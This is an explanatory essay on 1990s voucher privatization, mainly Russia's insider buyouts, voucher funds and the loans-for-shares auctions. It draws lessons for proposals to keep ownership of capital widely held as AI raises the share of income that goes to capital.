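# Lessons from voucher privatization for keeping AI-era capital ownership widely held

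## What was voucher privatization, and what does it have to do with AI?

Voucher privatization transferred state companies to private owners by giving citizens vouchers to exchange for shares. Russia, Czechoslovakia and several other former communist countries issued these vouchers in the early and mid-1990s, free or for a small fee. Citizens could exchange them for shares themselves or hand them to a fund that bought shares with them. Vouchers were the best-known form of *mass privatization*, the economists' term for transferring many state companies at once, largely free of charge, to a large part of the population. Within a few years, control of most of the companies had passed to managers, funds or other large owners. This history is relevant to proposals from 2025 and 2026 to give citizens a stake in AI companies or in capital generally, because those schemes would also start with wide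 ownership and then have to maintain it.

### What a share gives its owner

A share is a fraction of a company's ownership. If a company has 1,000 shares, someone with ten of them owns 1 percent. A share gives its owner *income rights*, which are claims to dividends (the part of the profit that the company pays out to its owners) and to the money from selling the share. It also gives its owner *control rights*, chiefly a vote at the shareholders' meeting, where owners appoint the directors who hire and fire the managers.

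Someone who owns 1 percent of a company collects 1 percent of its dividends, but when a majority vote decides a matter, that person's 1 percent of the votes usually doesn't affect the outcome. Most citizens who took part in a voucher program lacked influence in this way from their first day as shareholders.

### How a voucher became a share

Governments distributed vouchers on different terms. Czechoslovakia charged each participant about $35 and Russia about 50 cents, according to *Voucher privatization* (1994) by Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who advised the Russian program. Czechoslovak vouchers carried points that could only be used for bidding, while Russian vouchers had a face value of 10,000 rubles. The face value made the vouchers look like a real gift and the program harder to cancel, but there was a risk that people would feel cheated if the market price fell below it, as it soon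 did. Russia let people sell their vouchers, while Czechoslovakia, Lithuania and Mongolia forbade it.

Then came the exchange, and here someone had to find prices for thousands of companies that had never had one. Czechoslovakia put all the companies up at once, at starting prices in points, and ran several rounds of bidding:

- If people asked for fewer shares than a company had on offer, they got what they asked for, and the price of the remaining shares dropped for the next round.
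- If they asked for slightly more, everyone's order shrank in proportion and the bidding for that company ended.
- If they asked for far more, nobody got anything and the price rose for the next round.

Russia auctioned its companies one by one, partly because it had so many and partly because managers had to consent. Ordinary bidders tendered vouchers without naming a price. In an example from Boycko and colleagues, a company offers 1,000 shares. If people tender 40 vouchers, each voucher buys 25 shares; if they tender 4,000, each buys a quarter of a share. Every ordinary bidder got something, but a voucher bought less in a popular company. Professionals could instead state how many shares they wanted and the most they would pay. Suppose that, in the 40-voucher case, a professional also wants 200 shares and will pay up to one voucher for every 16. The 40 ordinary vouchers now share the other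 800, so each buys 20 shares instead of 25, and the professional pays the same price, ten vouchers for 200 shares. The informed bid was meant to raise the price for everyone in this way, so that small bidders paid a price that reflected somebody's knowledge of the company.

The last step was registration. A share exists as an entry in a list of shareholders, and a company pays dividends to the people on that list and counts their votes.

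Poland instead planned to put shares of about 400 companies in ten funds and give every citizen a share in each fund, so citizens would not bid for companies.

| Country | Main years | What citizens received |
|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | 1991–1995 | Vouchers exchangeable for shares |
| Lithuania | 1991–1995 | Vouchers exchangeable for shares |
| Czechoslovakia, then the Czech Republic | 1992–1994 | Points for bidding, which holders could also hand to funds |
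| Russia | 1992–1994 | Vouchers with a face value in rubles, free to trade |
| Slovenia | from 1993 | Certificates exchangeable for shares in companies or funds |
| Poland | from 1995 | Certificates exchangeable for shares in state-organized funds |

### Why reformers gave the companies away

The obvious alternative was to sell the companies, as Britain, Chile and Mexico had done. Boycko and colleagues concede that the economic case for sales is stronger, since the bidder who can get the most value from a factory will tend to pay the most for it. They argue for giving companies away mainly on political grounds.

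The state had owned nearly everything, so citizens had little money to buy companies with. One estimate put the private wealth available for purchases in Poland and Czechoslovakia at 1 to 10 percent of the companies' book value (their value in the accounts), which was itself artificially low. Small savings alone would only have meant low prices. The bigger problem was that black-market traders and former communist officials held most of the savings, and the other likely buyers were foreigners. Poland had tried sales, and the public saw them as a sellout to the Germans.

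Speed was another reason to use vouchers. Russia had more than 25,000 companies to privatize, while Chile and Mexico had a few hundred. Selling a few companies a month would have taken a century, and managers were already stealing state property on a massive scale.

Vouchers also built public support for privatization. People took an interest because they could choose what to do with their vouchers (in Russia, the number five song on the hit parade was about privatization), and they had something to lose if the program stopped. When a less reform-minded government took office in Russia in January 1993, it could not halt privatization without making everybody's voucher worthless. Managers benefited too, and no program tried to take control away from them completely, because they could have wrecked it.

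Boycko and colleagues were advisers defending a design they had helped to make, and they finished the text in September 1993, before anyone could know how things would turn out. Their account is still very useful evidence on one point, because it runs against the later picture of reformers who dreamed of a nation of small shareholders. They did not want ownership to stay scattered, because they thought thousands of small shareholders would never keep watch over a manager, and they counted the appearance of large owners as a success. They favored letting Russians sell their vouchers partly because investors could then assemble large blocks. Once trading began and workers sold their shares, they wrote, "further consolidation of ownership is likely".

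Some of what happened next was therefore part of the plan. The reformers wanted wide participation at the start for political reasons, and strong private owners afterwards for economic ones. Anyone who now wants citizens to keep their stakes has a different goal from the reformers, and the voucher programs are a fair test of that goal only where a government built in some protection for it.

### What "reconcentration" can mean

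Writers often say that ownership "reconcentrated", meaning it returned from many hands to few. The word covers at least three things that can happen to a citizen with a share.

**The citizen sells the income rights for cash.** Whether this is a loss depends on the price. A family may choose to sell at a fair price to repair its roof, but one that sells for a bottle of vodka, not knowing what the company is worth, loses most of the gift.

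**The citizen keeps the share but loses control.** Someone else gathers enough votes to run the company, or the citizen holds a share in a fund whose managers do the voting. The citizen may still receive dividends. A well-run pension fund works this way, and its members seldom complain.

**The citizen keeps the shares, but the people in control take their value.** They might sell the company's output cheaply to a firm of their own (*self-dealing*) or issue new shares to themselves at too low a price (*dilution*). Suppose a company is worth $1,000 and has 100 shares, of which a citizen owns ten, worth $100. The managers issue 100 new shares to themselves at $1 each. The company is now worth $1,100 and has 200 shares, so the citizen's ten are worth $55. The loss comes from the low price of the new shares. If the managers had paid the fair price of $10 a share, the citizen's stake would still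 have fallen from 10% to 5%, but the ten shares would still be worth $100.

These outcomes call for different remedies. A *transfer restriction*, a rule that forbids or delays selling, prevents the sale but does nothing about the managers' private firm. It may even make matters worse, because shareholders can't sell their shares in a company that its managers are stripping of its assets.

### The largest owner's share

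Studies of the voucher countries usually measure concentration in each company by C1, the percentage of equity held by the largest single shareholder. C1 is a reasonable gauge of control, though a shareholder can control a company with well under 50 percent. If one owner has 30 percent and 50,000 former voucher holders have the other 70, the large owner wins every majority vote alone unless small holders with more than 30 percent of the equity vote the other way. C1 can also understate control. If two funds under the same manager each hold 20 percent, C1 is 20 even though the manager votes 40 percent of the shares.

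C1 does not measure how wealth is distributed among households. Under the Polish plan that Boycko and colleagues describe, one fund would hold 33 percent of each company and the nine others 3 percent each. C1 would have been at least 33 everywhere, even though every citizen owned the same amount of every fund. If twenty families instead each owned 5 percent of every company, C1 would be only 5, but those families would own everything. A rise in C1 after privatization is therefore evidence that somebody gained control of companies. To learn whether citizens became poorer, we also need to know who ultimately owns the large stake and what the small shareholders received.

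### Why the question has come back

Most people live on wages. Economists divide a country's income into the *labor share*, which goes to people for their work, and the *capital share*, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, companies and other assets. If AI takes over the work, the labor share shrinks, and a household's income depends more on what it owns.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, put this into a small model. Output comes from physical capital $K$, which includes robots and computing hardware, combined with cognitive input $S$, the thinking that directs the machines. People can supply $S$, or AI software can. Their example of a production function is

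$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\theta} + (1-\alpha)S^{\theta}\right)^{1/\theta}, \qquad \theta < 0.$$

The negative $\theta$ means that hardware and thinking are complements, so a great deal of one is of little use without more of the other. If each earns roughly what it contributes, the capital share is $\alpha (K/Y)^{\theta}$, which rises as hardware becomes scarcer relative to thinking. For example, when $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\theta = -1$, the capital share is $S/(S+K)$. It is 50 percent with equal amounts of thinking and hardware, and 90 percent with nine times as much thinking as hardware.

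The capital share then depends on whether any essential tasks still need a human. If some do, human work is the scarce input, and the capital share settles below one, with wages making up the rest. If AI can do every essential task, software can multiply until it fills all the available hardware, human work becomes irrelevant to output, and the capital share tends to one. In both cases, the share that goes to AI software tends to zero because software is easy to copy. If that is right, in the long run a citizen would do better to own chips and robots than a stake in a company that has only a model to sell.

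The assumptions are strong, and Growiec and colleagues are open about most of them. AI must substitute for people in *all* essential tasks; if it does so in only nearly all, the model gives the other result. Payment must roughly follow contribution, but a company with a lasting monopoly on the best model could presumably keep charging for it. People must also keep their property rights, so the AI must neither seize the capital nor earn income for itself. The model doesn't specify preferences or market structure, so it gives no dates or magnitudes. The capital share reaches one only if cognitive input outgrows hardware without limit, but a baseline assumption is that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, which would stop the share short of one. The share might still get very close to one, and the direction of the result would not change, but "tends to one" is best read as "becomes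 very large".

With wages gone, income before taxes and transfers becomes as unequal as capital ownership, which is already very unequal in the United States. The richest 1 percent of households held 50.9 percent of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026) reports from the same Federal Reserve data that the top tenth held 88 percent, the next four tenths about 11 percent, and the bottom half 0.6 percent. These figures exclude pensions and retirement accounts, through which the middle class holds much of its stock, but including retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's portion only to about 82 percent.

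The decimals make these figures look slightly more precise than they are. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that staff divide each quarter's national totals among households using a survey that runs every three years, projecting forward from the latest one. The trend is still clear. In the Fed's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* series, the share held by households between the middle and the top tenth rose from 17.2 percent in the third quarter of 1989 to a peak of 21.2 percent in 2002, then fell to 11.6 percent at the start of 2026.

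Wide participation has not prevented this. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports that about 56 percent of American families owned stock in 2025, counting funds and retirement accounts, down from 58 percent three years before. Among the 19 percent that held shares directly, the median holding was $30,000 and the average was $524,300.

Growiec and colleagues conclude that a policy for a fully automated economy has to target the ownership of capital or the income from it. The two approaches they favor are a basic income that the state funds by taxing capital and *universal basic capital*, which gives every citizen a personal holding of income-producing assets. They say these holdings "should not be transferable or accumulable", or the policy would lose its effect on inequality, but they state this in a single sentence and do not model it. A ban on transfers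 would stop citizens from selling their holdings, but they could still lose every shareholder vote, and a manager could still divert the profits to a firm the manager owns.

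## What did Russians do with their vouchers, and who ended up with the shares?

Nearly every Russian collected a voucher in the winter of 1992–93, but most people could use it to bid for only a small part of Russian industry. Before the public could bid for a company, its workers and managers could buy a large block of shares, usually 51 percent, at a price well below what outsiders later paid. When the program ended in mid-1994, insiders held about 60 to 65 percent of the typical privatized company. Managers had much more control than their own shares gave them, and many planned to buy out their workers.

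### How a state factory got its shareholders

The government first sorted the companies, giving the small shops to local authorities, which sold most of them for cash. Major companies in defense and natural resources could go private only if the whole cabinet agreed, and in 1993 it generally didn't. Large companies in lighter industries such as textiles, food and furniture had to take part, and thousands of others volunteered.

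Each participant then became a joint-stock company with a charter, a board and shares, all of which the state initially owned. The director appointed a small commission, which had to value the company at its book value as of July 1992. Inflation exceeded 1,000 percent that year. Contributors to Lieberman and Nellis's *Russia* (1995), a World Bank volume, point out that using book value therefore transferred a great deal of wealth to anyone who could buy at the official valuation.

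Only the insiders could do so. They bought shares in a *closed subscription*, a sale limited to the company's own workers and managers, and the workforce voted on the terms. The free-share terms applied unless a two-thirds majority chose another option.

| Option | What insiders could take | Price | Companies choosing it by March 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free shares (officially option 1) | 25% nonvoting and 10% voting for the workforce, 5% voting for top managers | The 25% free, the 10% at a discount of 30% to book value, the 5% at book value | 21% |
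| Majority (option 2) | 51%, all voting | 1.7 times book value | 74% |
| Managers' contract (option 3) | 20% for managers who met a contract to run the company, 20% for the whole workforce | Book value for the managers' part, 30% less for the rest | 1% |

At least 29 percent of the shares then had to go to public auction for vouchers. Regional officials ran most of the auctions, with five to twenty companies on offer at a time. Some officials tried to keep out bidders from elsewhere, which was one reason the government added a national auction system in 1993. The 9,446 companies that held auctions up to February 1994 sold 21 percent of their shares on average, so many fell short of the 29 percent minimum. A local property fund, the state office that handled sales, kept the remaining shares.

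Each voucher cost 25 rubles, or 5 cents at the exchange rate of the time, according to *Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny 1993). By the end of January 1993, people had collected almost 97 percent of the roughly 150 million vouchers.

Russia nearly banned people from selling their vouchers. In 1991 parliament passed a law for personal privatization checks that nobody could trade, while the most radical reformers wanted no checks at all. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the privatization ministry, accepted the checks as a compromise but made them freely tradable, according to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher* (1994).

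### Why insiders took the majority

Workers and managers at three-quarters of companies turned down the free-share option, even though it was the better bargain, because they wanted control. Workers feared that an outside owner would cut jobs, managers feared for their own positions, and the majority option denied outsiders control from the first day.

A majority stake was also affordable for workers. The average company at auction had about 1,300 employees and an official value of 50 million rubles, according to Boycko and colleagues. At 1.7 times book value, 51 percent of it cost about 43 million rubles, or 33,000 rubles per employee. A worker could pay that with three or four vouchers, counted at their face value of 10,000 rubles each, which was roughly what a family had. Workers could also use the company's retained earnings, so the company was in effect paying for its own shares.

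The free-share option won mainly where the plant was too expensive for its workforce to buy, or where relations were so bad that managers did not want workers to have votes. Even there, insiders usually ended up in control. They started with 15 percent of the equity in voting shares. The property fund held 60 percent but could vote only 20 percent of the equity, so insiders had 15 of every 35 votes, or 43 percent, before the auction began. They then bought more shares at the auction or from outsiders afterwards. Joseph Blasi, an adviser to the privatization ministry, interviewed the heads of 127 privatized companies for a chapter in Lieberman and Nellis. Nearly half of the companies had taken the free-share option, and all but seven of those had an insider majority.

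The reformers' original program contained only the free-share option. They added the majority option to win over members of parliament who were demanding full worker ownership, because without those votes the managers' lobby could have blocked privatization altogether. Boycko and colleagues concede that, with hindsight, the workers' benefits look very high.

Insider majorities also made the giveaway unequal from the start. By mid-1994 the privatized companies employed about 14 million people, less than a tenth of the population, and these employees had first claim on about half of the shares. Teachers, doctors and soldiers had only their vouchers, which they could use to bid for the roughly one-fifth of shares that went to auction. The value of workers' shares also depended heavily on their employer. At the auction prices of early 1993, a Moscow chocolate factory was worth about $3,800 per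 employee and the engineering giant Uralmash about $115.

### What people did with the voucher

In June 1994, shortly before the vouchers expired, a television news program had the Public Opinion Fund poll 1,201 people across Russia. The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher* gives their answers:

- 30 percent had sold the voucher.
- 28 percent had put it in a voucher fund.
- 18 percent had exchanged it for shares in companies: 10 percent in the company where they worked and 8 percent in others.
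- 12 percent had given it away.
- 12 percent had done nothing and said they would do nothing.

The margin of error was 3 percentage points. The figure for funds is consistent with the funds' own totals, which came to between 23 and 30 percent of all vouchers. Nobody can check the last figure, because the privatization ministry kept no count of unused vouchers. People who gave their vouchers away often gave them to relatives, so some vouchers stayed in the family. President Boris Yeltsin gave his to his daughter, and two women told the newspaper that they had given theirs to a parent who wanted to invest it. Vouchers that people sold or gave away remained in use and went to dealers, funds, managers and anyone else assembling a block.

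What a seller got depended on the date. The voucher traded at 9,200 rubles the day after its launch in October 1992, and by March 22, 1993 it had dropped to 3,950, while Yeltsin and parliament fought over reform. Yeltsin won a referendum in April, and by the end of June the price had passed 10,000. It came close to 50,000 on March 25, 1994, fell to 20,000 by June 1, and stood at about 27,000 when The Moscow Times reported the poll. (The newspaper's own articles differ a little on the low and the peak.)

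The voucher's price recovered less in real terms than in rubles. A dollar cost 445 rubles in January 1993 and 1,940 in June 1994, so a person who sold a voucher for 27,000 rubles in June 1994 got about $14, compared with the $22 its face value had been worth in January 1993. The newspaper compared the voucher's value to the price of a meal at Pizza Hut.

A person who bid at auction instead got two shares per voucher on average, each with a face value of 1,000 rubles. Boycko and colleagues calculated that, at auction prices up to June 1993, the whole of Russian industry was worth $5 billion to $10 billion, about as much as one large American company. Per employee, Russian manufacturers were worth a thousandth as much as American ones, although Russian wages were about a tenth of Western ones. Boycko and colleagues attributed the remaining hundredfold difference to expropriation, because buyers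 expected workers, managers and the state to take about 99 percent of the value before outside shareholders received any.

The comparison is uneven because they convert wages at a purchasing-power rate of 300 rubles to the dollar but share prices at the market rate, then roughly 1,000. Using the same rate for both, the unexplained gap is closer to a factor of 30. That is still enormous, and their explanation still seems the most likely. If so, people who took the cash weren't obviously making a mistake.

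### Voucher funds

Funds were the obvious choice for people who had no employer in the program and no wish to pick companies. Private sponsors set them up, and the privatization ministry licensed them. A typical fund gave ten of its own shares for a voucher, took the vouchers to auctions, and could charge up to 10 percent of its assets a year for management. (Funds elsewhere charged 0.25 to 3 percent, although Russian accounting rules valued the assets so low that the true rate was probably nearer 3 or 4.)

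About 500 active voucher funds collected 23.2 percent of all vouchers but ended up with only 5.7 percent of the shares in privatized companies, according to *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*. Lieberman and Nellis report that 624 licensed funds collected more vouchers, 45 million or about 30 percent, which would make the gap wider.

The main reason is that funds had to bid at open auctions while insiders bought in closed sales. Under the majority option, insiders paid 1,700 rubles for a share with a face value of 1,000 rubles. A voucher, counted at its face value of 10,000 rubles, therefore bought almost six shares in a closed sale, compared with an average of two at auction. A worker at a privatized company got about three times as many shares for a voucher as a pensioner who had put hers in a fund.

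Many vouchers that funds collected never reached an auction. By May 1994 the licensed funds had invested 27.6 million of their 45 million vouchers. Funds had little income at first because the companies they held shares in paid few dividends, so they sold vouchers to cover salaries and advertising. The government banned these sales in May 1993, but many managers ignored the ban. Some funds also bought shares at auction only to resell them at a profit to the company's own managers, which moved the shares from the public to insiders.

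Funds advertised loudly and often falsely. One offered a chance to win a luxury apartment in Moscow, and another claimed to hold a certificate of honor from the King of Belgium. Funds competed on dividends, and some advertised payments of several hundred percent, which about twenty people out of thousands had received. To pay any dividends, managers sold their most promising shares, paid tax on the gain and distributed the rest. When expenses had already used up the profits, they paid dividends with new subscribers' money. Mark St. Giles and Sally Buxton, who wrote the chapter on funds in Lieberman and Nellis, warned that such funds could become Ponzi schemes without anyone intending it.

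Other sponsors stole the vouchers. In February 1993 the sponsors of a St. Petersburg fund disappeared with at least 300,000 of them. Vouchers were bearer documents, like banknotes, so whoever had them could spend them. The rules required each fund to keep its assets with a separate depository, but banks refused the work because they did not think it would be profitable. Many funds and management companies then set up their own depositories, which were often run by the people they were supposed to monitor.

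Some operators avoided licensing by calling themselves trust companies, or by buying vouchers from their subscribers for cash and arguing that this put them outside the rules for voucher funds. By June 1994, according to The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization*, television news reported almost daily on people who had put their voucher in an unlicensed fund that collapsed while its directors vanished with the proceeds. There seems to be no total for these losses, and the poll can't be used to estimate one because it recorded what people did with their vouchers, not what they got back.

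### Who owned the companies in 1994

The state kept no systematic record of who owned the new companies, so the evidence comes from surveys of managers. Blasi and Katharina Pistor, another researcher at the privatization ministry, ran small surveys in 1993, and Blasi then extended his to 127 companies. Radygin (1996), in *Residual Divestiture Following Mass Privatization*, gives typical ranges for ownership in spring 1994.

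| Survey | Companies | Insiders | Outsiders | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blasi, first sample (1993) | 19 | 70%, of which managers 17% | 14% | 16% |
| Pistor (1993) | 36 | 61% | 19% | 19% |
| Blasi, larger sample (April 1993 to March 1994) | 127 | 65%, of which top managers 8.6% | 21.5% | 12.9% |
| Radygin (spring 1994) | Not stated | 60–65% | 18–22% | Up to 17% |

The estimates for insiders agree well enough to trust. Insiders held about two-thirds of the shares, and nine out of ten companies in Blasi's larger sample had an insider majority. The managers' share is much less certain. In the first sample it ranged from 3 percent at a trucking company to 60 percent at a food company, so a few extreme cases can change the average a lot. The median in the larger sample was only 5 percent. Managers were also reporting their own holdings, at a time when many were quietly trying to buy more.

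Outside ownership was already fairly concentrated. More than half of the 127 companies had at least one outside holder with over 5 percent of the shares, and in those companies these holders had about 20 percent on average. The surveys do not give the largest owner's share. They also cannot show how much of the country's wealth any household had, because the same investor could own shares in many companies, and an "outsider" might be a fund with thousands of members or a friend of the director.

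There is less evidence on ownership after 1994. In *The choice of ownership structure*, Sprenger (2010) used a large dataset on Russian manufacturers and found that insider stakes were high at the end of the program and then gradually fell. Radygin describes shares moving in 1994 and 1995 towards managers and, at companies that could attract them, large outside investors such as banks and funds. Both accounts can be true if workers lost shares faster than managers gained them, but a total for insiders can't show whether this happened because it combines the two groups.

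### How managers gained on their workers

Managers could control a majority of the votes without owning a majority of the shares, because they had the votes of workers who depended on them for a job. Fewer than a tenth of the companies in Blasi's survey let shareholders vote in secret. People usually voted by a show of hands, and employees at larger companies sent representatives to the meeting with their votes. Almost all the managers who described a meeting in detail said they could predict the main decisions beforehand. Managers held most of the board seats in over 90 percent of the companies, while fewer than 5 percent had a board member from the ordinary workforce.

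Managers also wanted the shares. More than three-quarters of the managers said that the top five to ten people should ideally own over a third of a large Russian company. The head of a department store with 1,100 employees in Nizhny Novgorod wanted its fourteen top managers to own a majority, including 33 percent for the general director, and planned to buy the workers' shares to achieve this. "Now all employees are shareholders but not an owner," the manager said. Of 25 senior managers Blasi asked, about half planned to buy their employees' shares, and about a third planned to collect the workers' votes in a trust or by proxy.

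Some managers borrowed from the company to pay for the purchases. Others tried to keep the price down at the auction. The managers of the Hotel Minsk in central Moscow disguised the company's name, presumably so that they could buy more of the shares themselves. This failed, and the auction valued the hotel at $8.4 million, more than twice the figure for Uralmash. In early 1993 managers also lobbied for a new option that would have let insiders buy 90 percent of a company on state credit, with the general director voting the shares, but the government defeated the proposal.

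Workers who wanted to sell to someone other than their managers often couldn't. In a survey of voucher funds, 43.5 percent reported that company managers prevented workers from selling shares, according to *Sellers of Shares to Voucher Funds*. This was a kind of transfer restriction, but the managers who enforced it were also the most likely buyers. A worker who can sell only to a manager presumably has to accept the manager's price, and one who keeps the shares still votes them while the manager watches.

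Outsiders who found a seller still had to get onto the shareholder register. Management kept the register in every company Blasi's team visited, and in the same fund survey 27.8 percent of funds reported trouble getting managers to record their purchases. An investor could pay for a share and still have no vote or dividend because the director refused to record the purchase. Boycko and colleagues report that managers also rigged votes, threatened to dismiss workers who supported a challenger, physically threatened challengers at shareholder meetings, and illegally rewrote company charters to give each shareholder one vote regardless of how many shares he owned. At the Vladimir Tractor Works, a Harvard Business School graduate who had once worked there bought 6 percent of the shares and stood for chief executive, but lost to the incumbent.

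It is hard to say how common each practice was. The fund survey covers only companies in which funds were trying to buy shares, and the stories of threats and rigged votes come from advisers who wanted outside investors to win. But control of registers is well documented, and it would have made the other abuses easy.

The government responded by ordering companies with more than 1,000 shareholders to use an outside registrar. Decrees in late 1993 also limited employees to a third of the board seats and required cumulative voting, which lets small shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. Few companies seem to have obeyed at first. When Blasi's team asked about cumulative voting in February and March 1994, directors were very reluctant to discuss it, and several companies had redesigned the procedure so that insiders kept control of the result. Outsiders sat on the boards of 8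 of the 25 companies visited in those months, but Blasi found no evidence that the new rule had put them there. Private deals with management seemed a better explanation.

Managers also had a say in the sale of the state's remaining shares. They liked investment tenders, in which a buyer wins by promising to invest in the company, because managers could help write conditions that suited a friendly bidder. Boycko and colleagues say these tenders often amounted to a giveaway to managers, their relatives and their friends. Excluding the handful of very large companies the government sold separately, about 900 sales of state holdings went through in 1995, out of some 7,000 companies. Radygin's explanation is that a state holding fetched a good price only while rivals were still fighting for control, and that once somebody had won, nobody else wanted to buy.

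## How did a few owners come to control Russia's largest companies?

Many of the new owners were already running the companies. The Soviet-era managers of the gas, oil and metals industries, known as *red directors*, used the voucher program to secure their position. A handful of bankers also became owners in 1995 and 1996 through *loans for shares*. Under this scheme, the government pledged blocks of company shares as security for loans and then did not repay them. People who talk about "the oligarchs" usually mean these bankers.

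### How much of the wealth came from vouchers

Vouchers could not have made many people rich at the time. At the June 1994 price of about $14, all 150 million together were worth about $2 billion. The great fortunes came later, when large blocks of shares multiplied in value. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, calculates that $150 million spread over the main Moscow share index in November 1995 would have grown to $5.2 billion by May 2008. At that rate, $14 would have become about $485. Few citizens could have earned this return, because the index followed the leading companies and most people who owned shares held them in an ordinary factory or a fund.

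Nobody seems to have worked out what fraction of the oligarchs' wealth began as vouchers, but at some companies managers clearly gained a great deal from them. The largest case is Gazprom, the gas monopoly. The government gave away 58.9 percent of it for vouchers:

- 33.9 percent went to voucher auctions that Gazprom itself ran in different regions.
- 15 percent went to its workers.
- 10 percent went to the company, which later sold the shares very cheaply to firms that relatives and associates of its top executives largely owned.

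The stock market valued Gazprom at $4.3 billion in October 1995, so that last block, a tenth of the company, was worth about $430 million. By 2008 Gazprom was worth $307 billion, and a tenth of it was worth about $31 billion. At the oil company LUKoil, managers and employees held at least 36 percent by 1996, and only a seventh of that stake came from loans for shares. LUKoil's president, Vagit Alekperov, had been the last acting Soviet oil minister. By 2004 he owned 10.4 percent of the company, a stake worth $6.7 billion in 2008.

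### Loans for shares, step by step

By the autumn of 1995 privatization had almost stopped. Parliament had banned the sale of stakes in oil companies, and by September the government had raised about $36 million of the $1.9 billion it had budgeted from privatization. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that the government get around the ban by borrowing against the shares instead of selling them.

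1. The government offered a block of shares in a company as security and held an auction for the right to lend it money.
2. The winner paid the loan into the federal budget and managed the shares in trust.
3. If the government had not repaid by September 1996, the lender could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit over the loan.
4. The government did not repay. The lenders ran the auctions and usually sold the shares to themselves, often through front companies.

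Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, lent the state $159 million against 45 percent of the oil company Yukos. When the state permanently gave up the shares, it received less than $1 million beyond the loan.

The scheme was meant to cover 43 companies, but their managers got most of them taken off the list, and only twelve attracted bids. The first auction, for 40 percent of the oil company Surgutneftegaz, took place in the remote Siberian town of Surgut on a day when the local airport was closed. The company's own pension fund won. In other auctions, the organizers disqualified rivals on technicalities, and the winning bids were just above the starting price.

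The government wanted money, and Anatoly Chubais, still in charge of privatization, also wanted to replace managers who were diverting assets and not paying their workers. Many people expected the Communist candidate to win the presidential election of June 1996, and he would probably have canceled the deals. Because the lenders could sell the shares only after the vote, they had a strong reason to keep Yeltsin in office. Treisman doubts that the government had to buy their support. Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in the scheme and still used his television network to support Yeltsin.

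The five largest stakes with a market price are below, in millions of dollars.

| Company | Stake | Winner | State received | Market value, October 1995 | Market value, August–September 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | 45% | Khodorkovsky | 160 | 291 | 298 |
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | Potanin | 230 | 264 | 321 |
| Sibneft | 51% | Boris Berezovsky | 107 | 128 | 230 |
| Surgutneftegaz | 40% | Its own pension fund | 88 | 288 | 795 |
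| LUKoil | 5% | Its own managers | 41 | 383 | 340 |

### Was it a giveaway?

Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova, three lawyers who had advised on the privatization program, criticized it in their 1999 paper *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*. They argued that Russia sold control of its largest companies cheaply to people who had already grown rich by skimming. The buyers then skimmed their new companies, since neither courts nor regulators could stop them, and used the money to corrupt officials and block laws that might have restrained them.

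Treisman agrees that the execution looked corrupt and that the winners squeezed out other shareholders "in ways fair and foul". He disputes most of the rest: he thinks most of the prices were normal, the stakes small and the later results good. (Neither side is wholly detached. Treisman had earlier written about the scheme with Shleifer, another adviser to the Russian program.)

Treisman compares what the state received for its shares with their stock market value. At October 1995 prices, the discount was 13 percent for Norilsk Nickel, 16 percent for Sibneft and 45 percent for Yukos. These look ordinary next to the average discount of about 34 percent at which governments elsewhere have sold shares in state companies. The red directors of Surgutneftegaz and LUKoil got larger discounts, of 69 and 89 percent. The 69 percent figure is too high because it leaves out $227 million in tax arrears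 that the Surgutneftegaz winner also had to pay. At the 1996 share price, though, the discount was large even with the arrears included.

The foreign comparison is weak. In an ordinary share offering many buyers split the discount, while here a single chosen buyer got all of it. The market price is also for small stakes that carry no influence, and a block of 45 or 51 percent normally costs more per share because it brings control. That difference should have been especially large in Russia, because outsiders' fear of expropriation kept share prices low, while the auction winner was going to run the company.

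The most damaging evidence comes from Treisman himself, who reports that more than once a disqualified bidder tore open his envelope to show an offer tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars above the winning one. Some of these bidders may not have had the cash, but in an honest auction the organizers would have checked.

Treisman persuasively defends the low prices of 1995 by pointing out that the shares were extremely risky. Berezovsky looked for foreign partners and found none. According to one of his associates, George Soros called the Sibneft stake worthless and offered odds of a hundred to one that the Communists would win and cancel everything. By August 1996, however, Yeltsin had been reelected, and seven of the stakes alone had a market value of over $2 billion. The government could have taken back the shares by repaying about $800 million. Treisman admits that he can't explain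 why it didn't, but he guesses that the people in charge were too busy keeping Yeltsin, who needed heart surgery, alive. The critics therefore seem to be right that the state sold far too cheaply.

Treisman's claim that the auctions were small is better supported. The pledged shares made up 8 to 10 percent of the Russian stock market in 1995, and the government gave away Gazprom shares alone that were worth more, about $2.5 billion. Berezovsky boasted in 1996 that seven bankers controlled half the economy, but the revenues of the bankers' main industrial companies came to about 6 percent of GDP. Of the 87 Russians on the *Forbes* list of billionaires in 2008, only eight had any connection with the auctions.

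That last figure slightly favors his argument because it is a count of people, regardless of how rich each of them was. It also leaves out Khodorkovsky, because by then the state had broken up Yukos, which had been worth $32.8 billion in 2003. Even so, loans for shares can't account for most of the fortunes.

### Yukos

The critics' main example is Yukos. It reported 1996 revenue of $8.60 per barrel of oil, which Black, Kraakman and Tarassova estimate was about $4 too low. If they are right, almost a third of the revenue never reached the company's books. The estimate is hard to check because the right figure depends on how much oil Yukos exported and what exporting it cost. The world price averaged $21 that year, but Russian producers sold much of their oil at home for far less. Revenue was also being diverted before Khodorkovsky took control. In 1995 the group's largest production company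 was selling its oil through Chechen gangsters.

Yukos controlled several subsidiaries that pumped the oil, and outside shareholders owned part of each. These shareholders lost their part of the profit whenever a subsidiary sold its oil too cheaply to a trading firm under the same control.

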